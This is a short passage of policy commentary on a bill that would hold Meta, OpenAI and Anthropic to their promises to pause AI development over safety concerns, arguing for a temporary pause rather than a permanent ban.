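His office also presented the bill as a way to hold companies to their own promises. Meta and OpenAI had said they would stop development if their technology became too advanced for them to operate safely, and Anthropic had made a similar promise to pause or delay new models. Those promises all depended on a safety problem that the companies might later fix, so they are a good argument for something like the conditional treaty or the bill's temporary pause, but not for a permanent ban.
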